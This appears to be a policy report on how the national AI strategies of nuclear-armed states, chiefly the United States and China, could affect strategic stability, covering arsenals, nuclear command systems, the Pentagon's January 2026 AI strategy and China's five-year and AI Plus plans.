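# National AI strategies of nuclear-armed states and their effects on strategic stability

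## Strategic stability and the two kinds of national AI goal

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Each has also said something publicly about what it wants from artificial intelligence (AI). A national AI strategy is a government's statement of these goals, and much of it usually concerns industry, research and public services. But the computing power, software and sensors that a state acquires for other reasons can also help it track an enemy's missiles or make decisions faster, and a rival that believes it is falling behind may change its nuclear forces in response. Whether this makes nuclear war more likely is a question about strategic stability, a Cold War term based on a simpler idea about which weapons would survive an attack.

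### Why a force that can survive deters attack

A state deters a nuclear attack when its enemy expects unbearable damage in return. That depends on the state's second-strike force, the part of its arsenal that would still work after an enemy struck first, rather than the size of its whole arsenal. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them rather than its cities.

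Britain is the simplest case. It has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea at all times. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that this submarine carries about 40 warheads of about 100 kilotons each, several times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. An enemy that destroyed every other British weapon would still have to find the submarine. If it could not, it would gain nothing by striking first, and a British prime minister would have no need to launch in a hurry.

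Missiles in fixed silos are easier to target because an enemy knows where they are. One attacking missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, and so threaten as many as ten silos. This gives a large advantage to whoever fires first, so the owner of the silos may feel pressure to launch before losing the missiles.

The incentive to strike first depends heavily on how many of the enemy's weapons would survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader in a crisis expects damage of 100 if the enemy strikes first, and puts the chance of that strike at *p*. The expected damage from waiting is then 100 × *p*. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive a first strike, retaliation would still cause damage of, say, 95, so striking first looks better than waiting only when *p* is above 95 per cent. If a first strike would cut the damage from retaliation to 20, the threshold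 falls to 20 per cent. Each leader also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which pushes both estimates of *p* upwards. The calculation leaves out much, including most leaders' reluctance to start a nuclear war at any odds, but it explains why strategists worry about anything that makes weapons easier to find and destroy.

### Two definitions of strategic stability

Another SIPRI study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability).

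Horowitz (2026) defines strategic stability more narrowly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. His definition centers on first-strike stability and leaves out arms building. Under first-strike stability, if both sides want to avoid war, neither feels pressure to attack first, even in a crisis. War remains possible, but only as a deliberate choice by a state that sees no other way to protect its core interests.

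China shows why the choice of definition matters. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, and the US Department of Defense believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. By the SIPRI definition, this build-up is a failure of arms race stability, and the failure is spreading, since advocates of a larger American force already cite the Chinese deployments. By Horowitz's definition, the same build-up could improve stability, because a China more certain of its ability to retaliate has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda think that China's apparent deployment of a few warheads on missiles, together with its new early-warning system, strengthens its second-strike force. SIPRI's wider definition suits the study of AI better, since a technological rivalry can change what states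 build years before any crisis.

### The nuclear command system and the clock

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are of no use unless someone can learn of the attack, decide what to do and get orders to the crews. The sensors, communications, procedures and people that make this possible form the nuclear command system, which specialists call NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications). States define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers a whole set of infrastructure. Despite these differences, the system's work falls into four steps.

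Infrared satellites first pick up the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars find the missile later in its flight. According to the US Department of Defense, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes. Officers then have to assess whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading. Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they authorise retaliation, and China appears to be building a system that works the same way.

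The third step is the decision, which in France the president alone makes. In China, nuclear units act on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body. The last step is to send the order to silos, mobile launchers, aircraft and submarines in a form that crews can authenticate. An enemy that blocked the order could stop retaliation without destroying any warheads.

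Kristensen and Korda say that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that analysts assume it mainly does supporting work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and monitoring forces. Because these systems are secret, outsiders have few ways to test that assumption or tell how large AI's role is.

All four steps must fit within the missile's flight time, so a shorter flight leaves less chance to discover that a warning is false. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. The first alert takes a few minutes, and radar confirmation, sending the order and launching take more, so a president might have ten minutes to decide. A missile fired from a submarine close to the enemy's coast can arrive in perhaps a quarter of an hour, and one fired between neighbours such as India and Pakistan can arrive within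 minutes.

The pressure is greatest on a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate, because it may think it must launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. A state with hidden submarines can wait to see whether any warheads land. Even so, some 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

### The nine arsenals

The stockpile and launcher figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column relies on official texts in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), a collection for diplomats working on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also uses two surveys of all nine nuclear-armed states, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances* and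 *‘No First Use’ and Nuclear Weapons* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

| State | Warheads in stockpile (deployed) | Main delivery systems | Declared posture on first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 (1,796) | 324 intercontinental missiles, 13 submarines, 60 bombers, many shorter-range systems | Allows it if conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus |
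| United States | 3,700 (1,770) | 400 intercontinental missiles, 14 submarines, 65 bombers | Allows it in extreme circumstances, to defend vital interests |
| China | 620 (34) | 475 intercontinental and 300 intermediate-range launchers, 6 submarines, 20 bombers | Pledges never to use nuclear weapons first |
| France | 290 (280) | 4 submarines, about 50 aircraft | Allows it in extreme self-defence; keeps the threshold vague |
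| United Kingdom | 225 (120) | 4 submarines | Rules it neither in nor out |
| India | 190 (12) | 88 land-based launchers, 48 aircraft, 3 submarines | Pledges no first use, with an exception for major chemical or biological attack |
| Pakistan | 170 (none) | 126 land-based launchers, 36 aircraft | Allows it; keeps the threshold vague |
| Israel | 90 (none) | 50 land-based launchers, about 50 aircraft, possibly 5 submarines | No statement; does not acknowledge having the weapons |
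| North Korea | 60 (none) | Land-based missiles of short to intercontinental range | Does not rule it out |

The nine stockpiles total about 9,745 warheads, of which Russia and the United States hold around 83 per cent. The figures for Israel and North Korea are educated guesses, as are the small deployed numbers for China and India. Only about a third of China's intermediate-range launchers have a nuclear role. The American and Russian figures will become harder to check because the New START treaty, which required the two countries to exchange data, expired in February 2026. A month later, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add warheads and stop publishing how many it has.

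Declared postures deserve at least as much caution. A no-first-use pledge does not change what the weapons can do, and CFR observes that adversaries have generally not believed such pledges. China long made its own pledge more credible by storing warheads apart from missiles, but it may now be relaxing that practice. The American posture in the table comes from a 2022 review that considered and rejected a no-first-use policy, and the government has been working on a successor. In August 2026, *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026) relayed an NBC report of a classified Pentagon strategy that would give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for regional war, against China or Russia. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that by late November two senators were calling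 on the defense secretary to drop the plans.

### Primacy and adoption

National goals for AI fall into two kinds. A primacy aim is a stated goal to lead every other state in AI. An adoption aim is a stated goal to use AI widely in the economy, government or armed forces, regardless of which state leads in developing it.

The difference matters to rivals because any number of states can adopt AI at once, but only one can be first. If the aim is primacy, one government's success is another's failure. Primacy also has no obvious end point because, as Horowitz points out, people keep redefining AI as whatever computers cannot yet do. Programs that play chess and Go, for example, were no longer considered AI once they had beaten humans. A government that sets out to match an enemy's missiles, by contrast, can count them and stop once it has as many.

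Either aim, primacy or adoption, can be dangerous, depending on how a state uses AI. A state with no hope of leading that buys foreign software to hunt for submarines may worry its neighbours more than a state that leads the world in commercial software but keeps it out of its missile forces. A state can also hold both aims, as China does with its target date for world leadership and its programme for spreading AI through its economy.

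Strategy documents, leaders' speeches, budgets and military directives all give evidence of what a government wants, but some commit the government more than others. A speech commits it to almost nothing and may be aimed at a domestic audience or investors. A strategy document at least records what ministries could agree on. Budgets are better evidence, because the government could have spent the money on something else. A directive that orders a particular command to field a particular system by a certain date is better still, but armed forces keep many of their directives secret, so this evidence is often the hardest to get.

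Conduct can depart from all four, as the nuclear record shows. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, yet Warsaw Pact records that Germany later obtained contained plans to use them in Germany at the outset of a war, even if NATO was using only conventional weapons. Britain announced in 2010 that it would cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but the stockpile appears to have stayed at about 225, and in 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260. Russia has wanted its Sarmat missile for years, but the missile is more than eight years late. A government can likewise plan against its stated AI goal, change it or fail to achieve it, and outsiders will find this harder to notice. Satellites can photograph silos and data centres, but they cannot show what software a headquarters runs or whether its officers trust it.

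### How a goal can reach the arsenal

An AI strategy can affect strategic stability in five stages. First, a government states a goal. Second, it invests, and its armed forces use some of the results. Third, rivals assess the state's current and near-term capabilities, which they may overestimate or underestimate. Fourth, if they conclude that their second-strike forces are at risk, they may change their nuclear posture by adding warheads, dispersing launchers or preparing to launch on warning. Fifth, the goal and the reactions to it affect each side's willingness to negotiate, since a state that expects to win a race has little reason to accept limits on it, and a state that fears losing may not trust them. The process can stop at any stage. For example, the money may not arrive, the software may not work, or the rival may not care.

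Researchers disagree about how strong the later stages are. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind could push a state to put more AI and automation into its nuclear forces, diversify those forces or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. Horowitz argues that a state is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident it is in its second-strike force, and that the danger is greatest early on, when people overestimate a new technology. On that view, the same American or Chinese breakthrough would alarm Pakistan or North Korea, which have no operational missile submarines, more than it would alarm Britain. Horowitz concedes that there is little evidence of how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems, so both his argument and the SIPRI warning from Su and colleagues are predictions.

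## The United States: a stated aim of dominance

The United States openly aims for primacy in AI. The first line of its main AI policy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), headed "Winning the Race", says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They compare the contest to the space race and want to win it because they believe whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The government's *AI Action Plan* website gives this reason in almost the same sentence, with "security" in place of "military".

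Officials have since used the word "dominance" repeatedly but with different meanings, and much of what they have ordered under that name is the adoption of AI.

### What dominance means in each document

In the Action Plan, dominance means having the most powerful models, exporting American AI, and having computing power, which is why a large part of the plan concerns permits for data centres, chip factories and the electricity grid. US grid capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, while China's has grown quickly. Washington would sell allies a full package of American chips, models, software and standards so that they use American AI and do not come to depend on a rival, while export controls keep the best chips from adversaries.

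The same plan also discusses adoption at length. It describes slow uptake, especially in large organisations, as a bigger obstacle to AI now than any shortage of models or tools, and calls for a "try-first" culture in industry. Federal employees whose work could benefit are to have access to the best language models. The armed forces are to list tasks suitable for automation, automate them permanently once the software works, and arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

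This part of the plan instructs defense and intelligence officials to regularly compare how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security agencies, and to adjust American efforts accordingly. This makes the two kinds of aim harder to separate, because measuring American adoption against that of rivals turns adoption into a race as well.

President Donald Trump's order of 24 November 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), also refers to a "race for global technology dominance". It compares the effort needed to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order requires the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers, federal scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform, train scientific models on it, and pick at least 20 research problems for it to work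 on. It gave the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them, subject to funding from Congress. Nearly all of this is the use of AI in science, and the only nuclear subject among the order's priority fields is energy from fission and fusion. Foreign governments may still take the comparison to the Manhattan Project seriously, since the same department runs the laboratories that design American warheads.

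The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) ranks AI higher and describes the goal more modestly. It lists among the country's vital interests that American technology and standards, AI first among them, "drive the world forward", and it includes AI among the fields that will decide future military power. It also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination". This need not contradict the Action Plan, since a government can want to lead in one technology without wanting to rule the world. But the strategy also says that the United States cannot let any nation become so dominant that it could threaten American interests, and a Chinese or Russian planner could apply the same rule to an America that dominated AI. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy, published in January 2026, gives AI much less space and treats it mainly as something for the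 defence industry to adopt.

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August 2026 to set research priorities for federal agencies, is the most recent statement of US aims and the most carefully worded. It calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. The strategy presents leading in AI more as a precaution than as a way to dominate other countries. Nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, will arrive or how it will affect security, and according to the strategy, a leading country is less likely to be surprised.

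They also accept that new technology might "upset strategic stability", which the Action Plan does not discuss. They write that in some fields "cooperative mutual restraint" can deny rivals an advantage more cheaply than competition can. Their examples are the bans on chemical and biological weapons and on placing weapons of mass destruction in space. They do not include AI, though agencies are to keep assessing where restraint would serve American interests. The line on undersea superiority may matter more to a rival's nuclear planners than the one on AI, because it covers hunting submarines as well as hiding them.

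### The military strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, has its own AI strategy. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026, and it was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation from that day. The strategy is better evidence of intent than the White House papers because it gives named offices orders with dates attached.

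The memorandum's stated goal is "America's Military AI Dominance", where dominance mainly means speed of adoption. Hegseth assumes that American companies make the best models, and he wants the armed forces to put those models to use faster than an enemy can adapt. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to demonstrate how to do this.

| Project | Field | Purpose given in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
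| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology innovators to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, for battle management from campaign planning to the strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-based simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
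| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million military and civilian staff the leading American models, at all levels of secrecy |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to deploy agents quickly and securely in office work |

Each project has a single leader and reports monthly. Each had six months, until early July 2026, to give a first demonstration to its intended users. Every military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow the first seven. Offices that refuse a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that make no real use of AI face a funding review.

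Project Grant bears most directly on deterrence, but it is also the vaguest of the projects, and Hegseth gives it only one sentence. Deterrence has traditionally relied on forces whose strength an enemy can see and expects to last. "Dynamic pressure" suggests varying what the enemy sees and measuring the response. This would be risky in a crisis with a nuclear-armed state, which could mistake a movement meant as a signal for preparation for an attack.

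Hegseth requires the department to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release, and to treat a supplier's ability to meet this deadline as a primary criterion when it buys. He also requires contracts for AI services to include the words "any lawful use", which the department's buyers had 180 days to introduce. AI companies commonly forbid some uses of their models in their terms of service. The clause removes those restrictions, so that only the law and the department's own policies limit what the armed forces do with a model.

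Those internal policies are under pressure. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law, and Hegseth wants obstacles cleared, including testing and certification. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an article on a US Air Force website, quotes Hegseth summarising the approach as "Speed wins; speed dominates". The memorandum's wording is blunter: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend. Accepting some unreliability to save time is defensible for office work, and perhaps for logistics. It would be a poor choice in a missile-warning centre, where a single false result could matter more than years of time saved.

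### Nuclear forces and the command system

The published text never mentions nuclear weapons or the nuclear command system, so it is hard to tell whether that bargain extends to nuclear forces. But the omission does not exempt them, because Hegseth addressed the memorandum to the commanders of all the combatant commands, including US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. On a plain reading, Strategic Command also had to name three fast-moving AI projects and appoint an officer to lead the integration of AI. Those projects need not involve warning or launch, since a command of that size has plenty of maintenance and staff work to automate. Any special instructions for nuclear forces are probably in the strategy's classified annex.

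Strategic Command's leaders have been more forthcoming. In an October 2024 speech, General Anthony Cotton, its commander until late 2025, described AI as a way to inform leaders faster and ruled out letting it decide for them. He told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

These statements are consistent with the formal American position that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That position still allows software to sort sensor data, estimate the size of an attack or rank the options, which could shape a president's decision even though the president would formally make it. Cotton presented that kind of help as the reason for using AI at all. The public record does not show how much of this software Strategic Command has fielded.

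### From the 2021 commission to "super intelligence"

The aim of leading in AI predates the current administration. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body created by Congress, concluded in March 2021 that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It recommended making the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025 and keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. It also urged the US government to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, President Joe Biden kept the goal of leading the world in AI, ordered agencies to use the most capable models, and combined both with safeguards and international rules.

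The aims of leadership, computing power and faster military adoption have therefore survived a change of party. The treatment of safety has changed most. Biden's memorandum made it a condition of use, while Hegseth treats many safeguards as delays and has told the department's AI office to bring all existing policy into line with the new strategy. However, the White House's Action Plan concedes that the inner workings of advanced models are poorly understood, which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake, and proposes research to fix this. It also directs government experts to test leading models for national security risks.

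Trump's statements have become more sweeping. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he renamed AI "super intelligence", promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. Stan found no official transcript, and accounts of the speech differed in places. Fox News reported that Trump also said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China. A week later, he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

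The renaming makes later remarks hard to interpret. In early November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, so he could have been committing to build one, but under the September order he could equally have meant that he supports AI. The context favours the second reading, because Trump was talking about working with American states that want more of the technology. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti also seems to have been unsure, since one version of its headline for *Трамп заявил, что полностью поддерживает развитие "сверхинтеллекта" в США* (2026) has "superintelligence" and another has "AI technologies". If officials in Moscow or Beijing choose the more alarming translation, the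 phrase could affect their plans whatever Trump meant.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They are unlikely to drop the aim of leading in AI, which both parties have supported since at least 2021, but they could change the conditions attached to it. The military strategy relies partly on money from the 2025 budget law, and later money will need new votes. Congress can also put safeguards into statute, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. It set a precedent in 2025 by writing into law the executive branch's restrictions on American investment in adversaries' sensitive technology. The safeguards would fit most naturally in the annual defence authorisation act. Trump could veto the act, though presidents seldom want to hold up a bill that funds the troops. If it passed, a president determined to move fast would still decide how to carry it out.

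### Leading in AI or using it

The administration makes three arguments for primacy, and they vary in strength. The argument about standards is plausible, since countries that build on American chips and models will find it expensive to switch. The insurance argument is stronger for a government that takes AGI seriously, because being surprised by a rival's breakthrough could be much worse than having spent too much on research. The weakest argument is that AI is a race somebody wins. The Action Plan compares it to the space race, but AI has no obvious equivalent to the Moon landing that would mark the end.

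In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that Washington's fixation on reaching AGI first draws attention and money away from using the AI that already exists. Both have worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. Nobody knows when AGI will come, or whether one breakthrough would settle the competition, and China is working hard to spread today's AI through its factories, government and armed forces. In their view, the United States could build the best models in the world and still fall behind a rival that made more use of slightly worse ones.

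Models have improved quickly since Horowitz and Kahn wrote their article, and doubts about how soon AGI might arrive carry less weight than they did. Their argument about adoption still holds, and the Pentagon's own rules lend it some support. If the armed forces get new models up to 30 days after the public does, owning the best model gives little military advantage in itself, and the advantage depends on how well the forces use it. Most of this is already in Hegseth's strategy and the adoption chapters of the Action Plan, so the dispute is narrower than the article's title suggests.

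Whether a government should focus on building the best models first or on adopting them widely depends on how long a lead in models lasts. If rivals can copy or match each new model within months, adoption determines who benefits, and a government that puts all its effort into being first is wasting some of it. If the best models speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few months could grow before a rival has had time to adopt anything, and "Winning the Race" is right to worry about who is in front. A rival that expected a lead to grow in this way would also have more to fear from American success.

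## China: leadership by 2030 and wide use across the economy

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The national plans issued since 2025 deal mostly with putting AI into factories, phones, hospitals and government offices, though they still include some language about leadership. Analysts disagree about which of the two aims drives policy.

### Three national plans

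The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) and said it wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. It acknowledged that the country lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was weak in high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The plan set goals in three stages.

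| Target year | Standing in the world | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the "world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

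Even in 2017, planners cared a good deal about the use of AI. They expected the industries around AI to be ten times the size of the AI industry itself by 2030. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan (roughly $1.4 trillion) in AI-related output by 2030, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter issue on that month's legislative session. This is similar to the 2017 figure, though the two may not cover the same industries.

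In August 2025 the State Council set separate numerical targets for AI adoption in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

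These percentages apply to agents and to devices such as phones, cars, robots and home appliances, so a 90 per cent rate does not mean that 90 per cent of the economy will run on AI. It is unclear from the targets whether the rate refers to devices sold or devices in use. Manufacturers may meet much of the phone target simply by releasing new models.

AI Plus also includes support for Chinese AI chips, very large computing clusters and research into new model designs. A follow-up policy for manufacturing, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, also combines the aims of wide use and leadership. Officials are to pick 1,000 benchmark enterprises and build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

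The legislature approved the third document, the five-year plan for 2026–2030, on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, one chapter covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and the next covers their use throughout the economy. The phrase about seizing "strategic advantages" refers to industrial applications of AI. The chapter on supply mentions general AI once, in a sentence that encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" as well as work on agents, robots and swarms. According to the newsletter, the previous five-year plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is organised around its productive use.

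### Racing for the frontier or spreading what exists

Analysts who think China mainly wants to spread existing AI (diffusion) can point to its adoption targets, which have numbers and dates, unlike its ambitions for general AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the five-year plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the business magazine Caixin, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 language models ranked highest that March.

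The reference to general AI is still new for a document of this rank. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* offers two explanations for the plan's caution: Beijing may doubt that scaling up current methods is the only route to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. The Chinese term is also looser than "AGI", since according to the newsletter it can mean "general artificial intelligence" and need not imply a machine that matches people at everything.

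Others see a bid for leadership. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" and quotes Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still talked about catching up with the United States. Trivium China connects the same phrase with technological self-reliance, which is a different goal, since a state can want its own chips so that nobody can cut it off without expecting to make the best ones. The South China Morning Post took a middle position, reporting that AI Plus stops short of pursuing AGI but that its attention to the foundations of AI suggests ambitions beyond immediate applications.

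Chinese companies provide stronger evidence of a race. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) collected statements by Chinese developers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese firms have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet the prospect of machines far beyond human ability.

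The two sides are partly describing different things, since a government can concentrate on diffusion while its companies try to build the best models. The diffusion reading fits the texts better as a description of state policy, but it is less convincing as a description of what Beijing would choose without constraints. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. A government short of computing power has good reason to emphasise cheap and widespread use whether or not it would prefer to race. If Chinese chips become plentiful, the share of new computing power that the state gives to a few enormous training runs will be better evidence of its preferences than the wording of its plans.

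### "Intelligentized" warfare

The armed forces could benefit either way, because both the 2017 plan and the five-year plan call for moving civilian technology into military use. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernization as three overlapping processes. Mechanization gives forces engines, armour and aircraft. Informatization connects them through sensors and networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI to interpret the data and help choose and carry out actions. Under the five-year plan, the PLA is to pursue all three together. Much of the work of intelligentization is improving networks and databases, because AI is of little use to a commander whose units cannot share data.

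The State Council's 2017 plan named three military uses for AI: support for command and decisions, wargaming, and defence equipment. The current plan puts more weight on weapons, calling for the rapid development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter an enemy's. The same paragraph promises stronger "strategic deterrence forces", a term that includes nuclear weapons, but does not connect them with AI. The 2017 plan does not mention nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026) points out in a SIPRI study, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, that the plan's only nuclear reference concerns security at power stations.

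The PLA's purchases give some idea of how it applies the concept. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examines nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state defence companies awarded in 2020. The contracts covered a wide range of uses, many of them routine, including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, training simulators and command software. However, they predate today's language models, and the PLA does not publish its most sensitive contracts.

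Chinese defence experts writing in military journals are less confident about AI than official slogans suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of these articles, found that they worried about poor data, weak networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems. Saalman's reading of Chinese technical papers shows that Chinese researchers closely follow American work on swarms, human-machine teams, and models small enough to run on equipment in the field. An article about an American system may mean that the PLA wants to copy it, defeat it or just understand it.

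Saalman also lists Chinese weapons that appear to use AI or related automation. They include bombers, radars, drones, uncrewed vessels and the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Because the government discloses so little, she relied heavily on technical, media and industry reports. Some of the functions she lists, such as precision guidance, existed long before modern machine learning, so a weapon's inclusion does not show that it runs anything like a current AI model.

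There is even less evidence about the nuclear command system. According to a report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, orders for a nuclear campaign would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint campaign command. Saalman infers that AI could help such a system sort sensor data and pass on warnings faster. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show what the PLA has installed.

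### What Chinese experts fear

Chinese scholars have written more openly about AI and deterrence than the government has. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University made an unusually full argument in 2018, summarised by Saalman. They argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers just by making retaliation less credible, even without destroying a country's ability to retaliate. Their example was American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, which worried both China and Russia.

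Uncrewed weapons that could reach their targets undetected would add to the danger by making an attack less risky for the attacker and more likely to succeed. Chen and Zhu feared both the pressure to strike first and an arms race that could push states to field AI they knew was unsafe.

Chen and Zhu did not consider this outcome inevitable. A country could harden its silos, deceive enemy sensors with false targets or attack the sensors. Hardening is the safest of these because it protects the missiles without interfering with enemy systems. An attack on sensors could look like the start of a first strike, and Chen and Zhu accepted that such countermeasures might cause accidental escalation.

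They also saw possible benefits. Better reconnaissance could give leaders of rival states that distrust each other more reliable information about each other's actions, and AI could help verify disarmament. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University made a similar case in 2022, adding that more reliable early warning could reduce misjudgement. However, reconnaissance good enough to confirm that an enemy's launchers have stayed in their garrisons may also be good enough to target them.

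Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, is more concerned with how officials would use the software. In an emergency, leaders may doubt the conclusions of AI in a nuclear control system if nobody can see how it reached them. Su and colleagues cite his concern alongside the risk of false negatives, in which a warning system misses a real attack. Fear of missing a stealthy precision strike could lead a state to automate more of its warning system.

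These writings are evidence of what Chinese specialists discuss, but only indirect evidence of what the leadership believes. Saalman notes that many of them draw on Western, especially American, work, so agreement between Chinese and American scholars is weaker confirmation than it appears. Still, the concern about mobile launchers fits China's circumstances. China had a small arsenal in 2018, and the silos it built later are consistent with a fear of losing the ability to retaliate, though there are other explanations.

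### Governance and the fear of losing control

Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of international rules for AI. In July 2025 the government published a global governance action plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which was established in Shanghai in 2026. In AI Plus, issued a month after the action plan, the government promised to treat AI as an "international public good", support the United Nations as the main forum for governing it and help poorer countries build their own capacity. This position serves China's interest in gaining foreign users for its models and a larger part in writing the rules, but it also leaves more room for negotiation than Trump's rejection of global control. China has called for human control of weapons but has declined to endorse several international declarations on military AI.

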